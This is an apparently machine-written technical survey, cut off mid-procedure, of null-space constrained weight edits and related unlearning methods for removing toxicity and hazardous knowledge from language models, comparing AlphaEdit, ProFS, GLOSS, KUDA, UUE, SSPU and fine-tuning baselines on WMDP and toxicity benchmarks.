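# Null-space constrained edits for removing toxicity and hazardous knowledge from language models

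## What a null-space constrained removal edit is

A null-space constrained removal edit is a change to the weights of a trained language model that stops it from producing one kind of content, with a restriction on the change to protect the model's other abilities. The content is usually toxic text or hazardous knowledge, such as how to enhance a pathogen or break into a network. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer of the model outputs a vector of numbers called an activation. Activations from ordinary text have large components along some directions and almost none along others. An edit that acts only along the second group of directions should have little effect on how the model processes ordinary text.

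The technique belongs to machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that adversarial prompts get around refusals, whereas a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it even after a successful jailbreak. For toxicity, the standard remedy is further training on human preferences. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) object in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* that this needs a great deal of data and computation, and that some models trained this way only route their activations around the toxic regions, which makes the training easy to undo.

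Every method in the field starts from two collections of text. The forget set represents what the model should stop producing or knowing. Li and colleagues used research papers from PubMed for hazardous biology and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set represents the abilities the model should keep. In principle it is all the rest of the training data, and *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a model retrained from scratch on that data as the gold standard. In practice nobody can use all of it, so researchers take a sample. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines harmless text on subjects close to the forget set with general text such as Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also collected harmless text on nearby subjects, but found that their method worked better with Wikipedia articles alone, since the model could relearn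 the unwanted material from retain text too close to the forget set.

### The MLP block as a store of associations

The language models in question are transformers, stacks of layers in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP block, or feed-forward block, then processes each token separately, in two steps:

$$k=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h),\qquad v=Wk.$$

A first matrix and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ turn the incoming vector $h$ into an activation $k$, and the output matrix $W$ turns $k$ into the block's output $Wk$. Newer models such as Llama compute $k$ from two matrices, one of which gates the other, but they still multiply $k$ by a single matrix $W$, which is the usual target of an edit.

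Editors read this as a lookup. The activation $k$ is a key, something like "the text is about the Eiffel Tower", and $Wk$ is the value stored under it, something like "Paris". Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, a re-test of the best-known null-space editor, trace this picture to experiments from 2022 in which the recall of a fact depended disproportionately on a few MLP blocks in the middle layers. If the picture holds, changing a fact means changing what $W$ returns for one key. ROME, the editing method that came out of those experiments, does it with a single update $D$:

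$$D=\frac{(v_1-Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}.$$

The edited matrix $W+D$ maps $k_1$ exactly to the new value $v_1$. For any other activation $k$, the edit shifts the output by $(v_1-Wk_1)$ times the overlap $k_1^\top k/k_1^\top k_1$, so every benign activation with a component along $k_1$ gets an unintended shift in its output. One such shift may be harmless. Suresh and Hariharan describe how, with ROME's successor MEMIT, the shifts from successive batches of edits accumulate, causing gradual and finally catastrophic forgetting.

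The lookup picture is also a simplification. Wang and colleagues stress that facts, grammar and reasoning share the same parameters. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that attention may contribute to knowledge as well, but they don't edit it because that would disturb how the model handles context.

### Why the outputs on retained text stay put

The null space deals with the overlap directly. Run the retain set through the model, record the activations that reach $W$, and stack them as the columns of a matrix $K$. For any update $D$,

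$$(W+D)K=WK+DK,$$
$$\text{so if } DK=0,\ \text{ then } (W+D)K=WK.$$

When $DK=0$, the layer returns the same outputs on all the recorded activations, however large $D$ is. This condition means that every row of $D$ is orthogonal to every recorded activation. The vectors with that property form the left null space of $K$ (most papers drop the "left"), and the recorded activations span the protected subspace.

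Suppose activations had only three entries and the third were zero on all benign text. The third column of $W$ would then always be multiplied by zero on benign text, so an editor could change that column without affecting benign outputs. The output for a hazardous prompt with the activation $(1,0,2)$ would change, because its third entry is nonzero.

Real activations do not line up with the coordinate axes so neatly, and editors find the free directions by an eigendecomposition of the square matrix $KK^\top$. If $u$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then $\|K^\top u\|^2=u^\top KK^\top u=0$, which says that no recorded activation has any component along $u$. Collect these eigenvectors as the columns of $U_0$ and form the null-space projector

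$$P=U_0U_0^\top.$$

Since $PK=0$, any candidate update $\tilde D$ becomes harmless to the recorded activations once it is multiplied by $P$: the product $\tilde DP$ satisfies $\tilde DPK=0$. The projector strips out whatever part of the update lay in the protected subspace and keeps the remainder. (Notation varies. Wang and colleagues write $N$ for this matrix, and other papers write $P^\perp$, keeping $P$ for the projector onto the protected subspace.)

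If the edited layer returns the same vectors for a retained text, every later layer receives the same input as before, so the model's final prediction is unchanged. This also holds when several layers are edited, as long as each update satisfies its own condition exactly.

In practice, the protection is only approximate. Large samples rarely leave a direction entirely unused, so methods count a direction as free when its eigenvalue falls below a threshold $\gamma$. The equality then becomes a bound, which Wang and colleagues state as $\|DK\|_F\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|D\|_F$ (the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries). A small error remains, and it grows with the size of the edit. The bound also applies only to text in the sample. Suresh and Hariharan call the protection local to a snapshot of the preserved knowledge, and their measurements on fact editing support this. After 2,000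 edits to Llama 3 8B, the score for leaving neighbouring facts undisturbed had dropped from 89.5 to 69.0. General performance held up to about 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. These results are consistent with the algebra, because texts about neighbouring facts have activations that overlap with the edited ones and need not be in the sample.

The constraint also limits what an edit can remove. An update of the form $\tilde DP$ changes the output for a forget-set activation $k_f$ by $\tilde DPk_f$, so it acts only through the part of $k_f$ that lies outside the protected subspace. If that part is zero, as Wang and colleagues note, no permitted update can change the output. A strictly constrained edit of that layer therefore cannot remove hazardous virology that produces the same activations as ordinary virology. Removing it requires accepting some damage or editing elsewhere.

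### Two operations under one name

Papers use the phrase "null space" for two operations that sit on opposite sides of the matrix $W$ and promise different things.

An input-side constraint multiplies the update by a projector on the right, $W'=W+\tilde DP$, so that the update acts only on input directions absent from the retained activations. This guarantee covers only the retain set. The effect on the forget set depends on how the editor chooses $\tilde D$, and a badly chosen update could fully satisfy the constraint and remove nothing.

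An output-side projection multiplies the weights themselves on the left. ProFS, the toxicity method of Uppaal and colleagues, is the plainest case:

$$W'=(I-P_{\text{toxic}})\,W.$$

$P_{\text{toxic}}$ projects onto the toxic subspace, the few directions in the layer's output that separate toxic from non-toxic sentences. After the edit, no input can make this matrix write along those directions, though attention and unedited layers still can. The guarantee now covers the unwanted content rather than the retain set, and a benign output loses any component it had in the toxic subspace. To limit this loss, ProFS first removes the average direction of non-toxic text, which corresponds to commas and other very frequent tokens, from its estimate of the toxic subspace. The edit can still loosely be called null-space constrained, because the toxic directions end up in the left null space of the edited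 matrix.

Methods for removing hazardous knowledge mostly constrain the input side. Wang and colleagues compute their update in closed form by solving a single least-squares problem. Fang and colleagues train step by step and project each gradient before applying it. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), Ju, Wang and colleagues also train, but they build the projector into LoRA, which learns a small low-rank correction and leaves the original weights frozen. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the same constraint to a LoRA update of the visual module in models that take images as well as text.

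A constraint based on hazardous data can also use a layer's outputs rather than its inputs. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a method for removing knowledge from a few examples, takes the MLP outputs $M_f$ that the forget set produces and looks for a transformation $D$ with $M_f^\top D=0$, so that anything $D$ produces is orthogonal to the unwanted outputs. The null space here belongs to the forget set. Wang and colleagues also compute their projector from MLP outputs, but they use it to protect the retain set. They leave $W$ unchanged and insert an extra matrix, an adapter, directly after the MLP block. The MLP outputs are therefore the adapter's inputs, and the constraint protects the retain set just as it would at $W$. Removing the adapter restores the original model, which is convenient for a company serving the model but means the method offers little protection when the weights are public.

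### From continual learning to removal

The input-side idea is older than large language models. Researchers in continual learning train one network on a series of tasks, and they found that each new task overwrote what the network had learned from the last. Ju and colleagues recount that one family of remedies projected the updates for a new task away from the directions that earlier tasks had used. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied this projection to fact editing in language models. They wanted to correct thousands of outdated or false statements in sequence without damaging the model's other knowledge. They reported that the projection, which adds one line of code, improved most existing editors by 36.7% on average. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the ICLR conference in 2025, according to NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects*.

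A fact editor has a new value to write in, such as a different city or prime minister, but an unlearner has none and must decide whether to supply a replacement. Wang and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Targeted unlearning trains the model to give a substitute, typically a refusal. *Editing as Unlearning*, an earlier adaptation of AlphaEdit to unlearning, used refusals or empty answers. Untargeted unlearning only trains the model away from the old answer, without specifying a new one. Wang and colleagues prefer the untargeted kind because training towards a fixed refusal may produce a surface habit and leave the knowledge intact. Ju and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a model that has merely lost its old answer may disclose part of the information or produce unrelated text, so they write a safe reply for every forget query and also penalise the old answer.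 Both worries are reasonable, and the invariance argument doesn't settle the choice because it concerns only what the edit leaves unchanged.

Output-side projection has a separate origin. Uppaal and colleagues subtract paired embeddings, an idea they took from earlier work on bias in language models. Their paper appeared in May 2024, some months before the first version of *AlphaEdit*.

### Unlearning by fine-tuning

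The mainstream alternative is still fine-tuning-based unlearning, which trains the model further on a loss that penalizes its forget-set behaviour, with no hard limit on the direction in which the weights can move. Three such losses are often used as baselines.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. A language model normally learns by raising the probability it assigns to each next token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. Gradient ascent lowers that probability on the forget set $D_f$ by minimising

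$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\sum_t\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A logarithm has no floor. The loss can go on falling long after the model has stopped producing the text, and the weights go on moving with it, often until the model can no longer write at all. A common patch adds a retain loss, $\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, with $\alpha$ setting the balance.

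NPO, from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), repairs the missing floor. It starts from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and keeps only the rejected half. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives the loss in its most readable form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

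The fraction $r$ is the probability of the unwanted answer $y$ in the current model divided by its probability in the original one. The loss cannot fall below zero. Each example updates the weights as it would under gradient ascent, but the update is multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely, which makes training more stable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

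RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on activations instead of answers. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\|a_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\|a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)\|^2,$$

where $a_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $a_0(x)$ the same activation in the original model, $u$ a fixed random vector, $c$ a scale and $D_r$ the retain set. The first term drives hazardous text towards a meaningless point, so that later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second holds benign text where it was. Li and colleagues first published a forerunner named CUT, which aimed at something more meaningful than a random vector: the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a hazardous subject and for "You are an expert at" it. In CUT they updated only the chosen layer and the two before it.

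RMU's second term and the condition $DK=0$ are both meant to preserve how the model processes benign text, but the loss term only penalizes changes. Training will still make such changes if they improve the forget term enough, and $\alpha$ determines how much is enough. Ju and colleagues' main argument for a projector is that a retain loss balances objectives without determining the directions in which the model may change. The two can be used together, and Ju and colleagues keep a retain loss alongside the projection.

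### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually measure toxicity by giving the model the openings of texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to draw out abuse, and having a separate classifier rate the model's continuations. The toxicity score is the average rating, and it applies only to those prompts and that classifier. Because swear words are easier to detect than polite contempt, a lower score may partly reflect cleaner vocabulary. A model that produces gibberish also scores well, so researchers report perplexity on Wikipedia text too. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary prose, and an increase signals damage.

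MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and a drop in the score after an edit is the standard sign of lost ability. The overall score can stay high even when a model gets much worse at a few subjects. CUT barely changed the overall score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, but sharply lowered its scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. MMLU also doesn't test writing. When Li and colleagues applied LLMU, an older unlearning method, to the same model, its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, yet it still scored 45.2% on MMLU, well above guessing.

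WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the corresponding test for hazardous knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (the first edition had 4,157). Each question has four answers, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The model's choice is the letter to which it gives the highest score. The test is a proxy because Li and colleagues did not want to publish a weapons manual, so they wrote questions on precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. To check the proxy, they held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Accuracy on those was similar to accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

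A model with a high WMDP score may still not be dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge, which is fair for an unedited model but much less secure after an edit. A score near 25% is equally consistent with removal, in which the weights no longer hold the knowledge, and suppression, in which the weights hold it but the model does not express it. The score could also come from a model too damaged to answer anything, which MMLU helps to rule out. Telling removal from suppression takes a different kind of test, such as a relearning test, which trains the edited model briefly and measures how much of the lost ability comes back.

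## Locating the layers and directions that carry toxicity or hazardous knowledge

An editor must first choose which layers to change and, for an output-side projection, find the directions to delete. Some procedures for this return single columns of a weight matrix, while others return directions or whole layers. The data they need ranges from one harmful prompt to a thousand factual statements unrelated to harm.

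### Toxic value vectors

The output of an MLP block is a weighted sum of the columns of its output matrix:

$$Wk=\sum_i k_i w_i.$$

Each column $w_i$, called a value vector, stays the same for every input, and only its coefficient $k_i$, an entry of the activation, varies. In their 2024 study of DPO and toxicity, Lee and colleagues looked for individual value vectors that push a model towards abuse.

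In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on two small models, GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B. The search needs a large set of comments labeled for toxicity, and they used the public Jigsaw dataset. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to tell toxic comments from the rest, and its accuracy was above 94% on both models. The probe's weights form a direction in the same space as the value vectors. The value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to that direction count as toxic (the similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones).

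Multiplying a vector by the model's output embedding matrix $E$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens indicate what the vector represents. For the toxic vectors in Qwen3, these were mostly swear words and sexual terms.

Lee and colleagues' main finding, as Duan and colleagues describe it, is that DPO bypasses these vectors. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also report that DPO suppresses the activations of the toxic parameters and leaves the model vulnerable to attack. In the equation above, the coefficients $k_i$ on the toxic columns shrink but the columns remain, so a prompt that raises the coefficients again can bring the toxicity back.

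Deleting the toxic vectors reduces toxicity very little. Duan and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Qwen3 1,199 prompts from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts and used a classifier to score the first ten tokens of each continuation. Switching off the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the average toxicity score by 0.08 on GPT-2 and 0.04 on Qwen3.

Duan and colleagues explain this by arguing that the remaining vectors can rebuild what the deleted ones contributed. Part of their evidence is that whether a vector promotes toxic text can depend on the sign of its coefficient. One vector in layer 20 of Qwen3, which the probe rates as non-toxic, promotes harmless fragments such as "adjacent" when its coefficient is positive and swear words when it is negative. Negative coefficients are common in gated MLP blocks like Qwen3's, because each coefficient is a product of two terms. When Duan and colleagues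 flipped the signs to steer away from the toxic direction, Qwen3's toxicity fell almost to zero.

The remaining value vectors could rebuild the deleted content. An MLP block usually has several times as many value vectors as output dimensions, so those left after a small deletion will normally still span the whole output space. It is less clear that the models do rebuild it. Each has tens of thousands of value vectors, and deleting 500 would also achieve little if toxicity were spread thinly over many more of them. Both explanations favour an output-side projection over deleting value vectors, because after the projection no combination of value vectors can write along the toxic directions.

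### Toxic directions from paired sentences

Uppaal and colleagues' method, ProFS (called DeTox in its first version), searches each layer separately for directions that carry toxicity. It needs pairs of otherwise similar sentences, one toxic and one not. Duan and colleagues used 500 pairs when they re-tested it.

The reasoning rests on a simple model of what an MLP block outputs for the two sentences of pair $i$:

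$$x_i^+=a_i^+\mu+\alpha Bf_i+\tilde B\tilde f_i+u_i^+,\qquad x_i^-=a_i^-\mu+\tilde B\tilde f_i+u_i^-.$$

Here $\mu$ is the direction of very frequent tokens, the columns of $B$ are the toxic directions, $\tilde B\tilde f_i$ is the context that the two sentences share, and $u_i^\pm$ is noise. Subtracting one output from the other cancels the context:

$$x_i^+-x_i^-=(a_i^+-a_i^-)\mu+\alpha Bf_i+(u_i^+-u_i^-).$$

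ProFS removes the $\mu$ term by centring, which leaves the toxic part and the noise. It then stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix and takes a singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how much of the difference lies along them. The top few directions span the layer's toxic subspace.

The subtraction cancels only what the paired sentences share. If the toxic sentences are also more casual than their partners, the subtraction leaves that difference in too. This seems to have happened in the re-test, where Qwen3's toxic directions promote tokens such as "kinda", "gotta" and "kidding" as well as swear words. Deleting such a direction could make a model more formal as well as more polite.

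The factor $\alpha$ measures how strongly a layer expresses toxicity. Where it is small, noise dominates the differences, and the decomposition returns directions with little meaning. Duan and colleagues checked this by projecting each layer's leading direction into the vocabulary. In Qwen3, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27, layers 7, 21 and 22 gave mostly crude words, while layer 0 gave "selected" and "message", and layer 27 gave "Conference" and "Broadcasting". They conclude that the middle layers carry toxicity and that the lowest and highest do not. Layer 12 does not fit this pattern well, since it is near the middle but gave fragments of administrative vocabulary such as "ratified".

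### One subspace for all layers

GLOSS, the method that Duan and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, pools the evidence from all layers. Every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so a direction found at one layer can be compared with a direction found at another. The procedure has three steps:

1. At each layer, take the leading singular vectors of the paired differences, as ProFS does, and treat them as candidates.
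2. Project each candidate $v$ into the vocabulary, take its $m$ highest-scoring tokens $T_v$, and compute the share that appears in a list of bad words $\mathcal{B}$, namely $|T_v\cap\mathcal{B}|/m$. Rank the candidates from all layers together and keep the highest.
3. Extract the principal components of the selected directions. These span the global toxic subspace, which GLOSS then projects out of MLP weights.

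The ranking discards the noisy candidates from layers where $\alpha$ is small. It also limits the search to toxicity that appears in vocabulary, though Duan and colleagues note that another signal, such as a classifier's score, could replace the list.

Their evidence that the layers really share a subspace is mixed. In one experiment they averaged each layer's activations over 1,000 harmless Wikipedia sentences, added 100 times a toxic direction from layer 20 of Qwen3, and projected the result into the vocabulary. The top tokens turned from harmless to obscene even at the first and last layers. Duan and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the projection is linear:

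$$E(x+100\,d)=Ex+100\,Ed.$$

If $Ed$ gives swear words high scores, a large enough multiple of it will outweigh $Ex$ at any layer, whether or not that layer uses the direction. The similarity between layers is better evidence. Some toxic directions are almost identical in adjacent layers, such as 20 and 21 in Qwen3, while others differ. Duan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of several distinct shared directions.

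A control experiment in *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), an earlier version of the work, tests more directly whether the directions matter by comparing the toxic subspace with random subspaces of the same size and at right angles to it. The preprint concludes that the toxic subspace captures directions specific to toxic behaviour. This subspace takes up less than 1% of the model's dimensions, but the preprint warns that projecting it out of all layers at once can seriously impair the model, so the layers to edit still have to be chosen.

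### A toxic layer from a single example

DINM, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, goes straight to a layer. They wanted to use knowledge editing against adversarial prompts, but fact editors usually locate a fact through its subject ("the Eiffel Tower"), and a long jailbreak prompt has no clear subject. DINM instead needs one adversarial prompt with a safe reply and an unsafe reply. It runs both replies through the model and picks the layer where the hidden states $h_\ell$, the running sums after layer $\ell$, are furthest apart:

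$$\ell_{\text{toxic}}=\arg\max_\ell\ \|h_\ell^{\text{safe}}-h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\|_2.$$

DINM treats the output matrix $W$ of that layer's MLP block as the toxic region and tunes it for a few steps towards the safe reply.

This method takes very little compute, but it is a weak form of localization. Each hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a large distance at one layer may have built up gradually before it. The safe and unsafe replies also differ in more than toxicity. GPT-4 wrote the safe replies under instructions to apologize, refuse and explain, whereas the unsafe replies comply with the request. The chosen layer may therefore be where the model most clearly separates refusing from complying, which could still be a useful place to edit.

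### Causal tracing and the sliding window

Hazardous knowledge has no equivalent of the bad-word list, and Fang and colleagues use causal tracing to find layers for KUDA. The technique comes from the work behind ROME and needs prompts with a known short answer. It runs the model three times:

1. In the clear run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researcher stores its activations and the probability of the first token of the correct answer.
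2. In the corrupted run, random noise on the embeddings of the input tokens stops the model from answering correctly. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise on "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays but the researcher puts back one stored activation, such as the output of one MLP block at one token. The run shows how much of the lost probability returns.

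Fang and colleagues average the recovered probability over prompts and token positions. If $p^*$ is the probability in the corrupted run and $p^*_{\ell,i}$ the probability after restoring the MLP output of layer $\ell$ at token $i$, the causal effect of that layer is

$$\text{CE}_\ell=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(p^*_{\ell,i}-p^*\right),$$

with the sums running over $B$ prompts of $T$ tokens each.

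The tracing prompts contain no hazardous material. Fang and colleagues used 1,000 general factual statements and traced each model only once, because tracing took over two hours for Zephyr-7B and almost three for Llama 3.1 8B. They justify this by showing that the effects are distributed similarly across layers for questions about Harry Potter and about BBC news. For these questions, they had to pick out the informative words with hand-made rules, since an answer may begin with a word like "The". The hazardous forget set differs even more from the general statements, because its texts have no single answer to trace. It is plausible that knowledge of virology sits in the same layers as the facts they traced, but this remains an assumption.

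KUDA chooses which layers to edit by their causal effect, their depth and whether neighboring layers also have a high effect. It takes the ten layers with the highest effect and sorts them by depth. Starting with the sixth in this list, it considers a window of four consecutive layers, from one layer before the candidate to two after it. If at least three of the four are in the top ten, KUDA edits that window. Otherwise it moves to the next deeper candidate, and if none qualifies, it uses the first window. On WMDP it selected layers 6 to 9, the window around layer 7. Fang and colleagues start in the middle of the list because, in their experience, the earliest high-effect layers handle generic features and the latest ones pass information to attention.

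Inside the window, KUDA trains only $W$. Fang and colleagues tested this choice by also training the attention value matrices of the same layers. Zephyr-7B's MMLU score then dropped from 57.1% to 33.1%, and its accuracy on hazardous biology was 41.4% instead of 29.9%, so the model lost general ability and kept more hazardous knowledge. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, the extra training lowered average WMDP accuracy by less than one point and MMLU by about 9 and 23 points, respectively. These results are good evidence against adding attention to the edit, but they don't show how editing attention alone would perform, because the MLP blocks changed in both conditions.

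### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) look for directions that carry hazardous knowledge in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. Their method, SSPU, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and many have a recognisable meaning. One feature in their experiments responds to terms about cyber threats. SSPU needs an autoencoder trained for the model being edited, and they used a public one for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features.

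SSPU runs the forget set $D_f$ (cybersecurity text from WMDP) and the retain set $D_r$ (Wikipedia text) through the model and records the strength $z_{j,t}$ of each feature $j$ at each token $t$. It then computes

$$f_j=\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_t z_{j,t}(x)^2,\qquad r_j=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{x\in D_r}\sum_t z_{j,t}(x)^2,\qquad \rho_j=\frac{f_j}{\max(r_j,\varepsilon)},$$

where $N_f$ and $N_r$ are the numbers of texts and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The ratio $\rho_j$ filters out features that are strong everywhere, such as one for punctuation. Among the features whose ratio exceeds a chosen percentile, SSPU takes the $K$ with the highest $f_j$, and their directions span a "relevant" subspace. The $K$ features with the lowest $f_j$ in the whole dictionary span an "irrelevant" one. SSPU's training then pushes hazardous activations into the irrelevant subspace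 and penalises weight changes outside the relevant one.

A feature's ratio depends heavily on the retain set. Wikipedia articles contain little program code, so a feature for ordinary programming could score low on $r_j$ and high on $f_j$, and be wrongly identified as hazardous. A retain set that includes harmless software text would provide a better contrast.

To choose a layer, Wang, Li and colleagues tested six of Gemma's 26. At each one they selected the top 10, 50 or 100 features, manipulated them while the model answered WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and measured the fall in accuracy. Manipulating layer 3's features reduced accuracy the most, and the effect shrank with depth. They therefore took their features from layer 3 and trained the MLP matrices that compute $k$ in layers 1 to 3, not the output matrix $W$.

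### The disagreement over layers

The methods for removing hazardous knowledge edit quite different layers. UUE, the adapter method of Wang and colleagues, edits layers well above KUDA's and far above SSPU's.

| Method | Setting | Layers edited | Grounds for the choice | Alternatives tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUDA | WMDP | 6–9 | Causal tracing and window search | 3–6, 3–9, 12–15, 14–20, 21–24 |
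| UUE | WMDP, Zephyr-7B | 12–18 | Earlier findings about middle layers | None |
| UUE | TOFU, Phi-1.5B | 10–15 | Earlier findings about middle layers | 1–6, 18–23 |
| SSPU | WMDP cybersecurity, Gemma 2 2B | 1–3 | Manipulating features at one layer | Features at 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 |

Fang and colleagues report that editing the middle layers (12 to 15) or the deep layers (21 to 24) failed to remove the knowledge effectively. Editing layers 3 to 6 was worse, since it left the knowledge in place and severely damaged the model. Selections from layers 4 to 9 worked consistently well. The boundary is surprisingly sharp, because layers 4 to 6 belong to both the failed shallow group and the successful range. Consecutive layers worked slightly better than selections with gaps, which sometimes removed more knowledge but tended to do more harm.

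Wang and colleagues ran their comparison on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Developers first fine-tune a model on all 200, and an unlearning method must then remove some of them, in this test 1%, or two authors. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Before editing, Phi-1.5B scored 0.95 on the questions to be forgotten (the forget set) and 0.93 on those to be kept (the retain set). Editing layers 10 to 15 brought these scores to 0.32 and 0.92. Editing layers 1 to 6 gave 0.39 and 0.67, so it removed almost as much but badly damaged the retained answers. Editing layers 18 to 23 kept the retain score at 0.92 but lowered the forget score only to 0.66.

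In both comparisons, very early edits do broad damage and late edits remove too little. The good range differs between them, and differences in model depth don't explain why. Scaled by depth, layers 6 to 9 of a 32-layer model such as Zephyr-7B correspond to roughly layers 5 to 7 of Phi-1.5B's 24, mostly inside the range that did the most damage in UUE's test. The middle group that failed for KUDA lies entirely within the layers that UUE edits in Zephyr-7B.

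The two methods also differ in other ways, however. KUDA trains $W$ step by step with a loss measured at the last edited layer, whereas UUE solves for a separate adapter at each layer. A model may also store facts about two invented authors, learned in recent fine-tuning, differently from biology learned throughout pretraining. Neither group tested the other's layers with its own method on the same model and forget set, so the best layers could depend as much on the editing method as on the knowledge.

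SSPU's choice of layer 3 is the least convincing of the layer choices. The test behind it measured the fall in accuracy on hazardous questions but not the effect on general ability. Disturbing an early layer affects every layer after it, and UUE's early-layer edits show that what looks like forgetting can be largely damage. Choosing the layer with the same WMDP questions used in the final test also makes the result look somewhat better than it should.

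### Whether localization predicts where an edit works

Hase and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2023. If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best at the layers where tracing finds it. They tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, then used ROME to write in a false answer at each of those layers. They measured success as the gain in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible gain.

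At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to overwrite rather than easier, as expected, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, metrics, models and datasets. They also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact, which is the closest of the four to unlearning. Tracing was related to success mainly in a task they designed to resemble tracing, and even there the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

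The regression's weakness is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last. Much of the variance attributed to the layer therefore probably comes from the last layer's poor results, and the other layers varied too little for tracing to predict much. The experiment still shows that an editor can overwrite a fact almost anywhere in the network, including at layers where tracing finds little sign of it. It is weaker evidence about removal, where the harder problem is to leave everything else intact.

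The layer ablations do not resolve this objection, and KUDA's partly support it. Layers 3 to 6 had the highest causal effect but gave some of the worst results. Layers 10 to 12 may also have high effects, and editing them caused severe damage. Tracing did help identify a broad range of candidates, since every layer in the successful range from 4 to 9 had a high causal effect and the attention-dominated layers from 14 to 20 did poorly, but it did not usefully rank the layers within that range. The window rule chooses among these layers by starting from the middle of the list, and Fang and colleagues based it on observing which layers gave good results when edited. KUDA's good results on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 suggest that the rule works on other models, though they don't show that neighbouring windows would have done worse.

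UUE's ablation shows that the choice of layer matters a great deal, as Hase and colleagues had also found. It provides no evidence about tracing, because Wang and colleagues took their layers from earlier literature. A proper test of tracing would compare windows of layers at similar depth but with different causal effects, or trace individual hazardous topics and check whether the results predict which layers are best to edit for removing each one.

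Until someone does that, trying several windows directly looks like a better use of computing time. Causal tracing took 2 hours and 10 minutes for Zephyr-7B. For a window of four layers, collecting and decomposing the retain activations and training for one epoch took about 18 minutes, so about seven trial edits would fit in the time tracing took. However, a developer can reuse the tracing results for later forget sets, and each trial edit also needs an evaluation, preferably on questions kept apart from the final test.

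## Building the protected subspace from general-capability activations

Each chosen layer needs its own protected subspace because every edited matrix receives different activations. The calculation is short and nearly the same in every method. The harder decisions are which retain texts to use and how small the activations from benign text must be along a direction before an edit is allowed there.

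### From retain texts to a projector

The procedure for one edited matrix $W$ has five steps:

1. Choose a sample of retain texts, such as passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Run them through the unedited model and record the activation $k_i$ that reaches $W$ at each of the $n$ tokens.
3. Average the products of each activation with itself:

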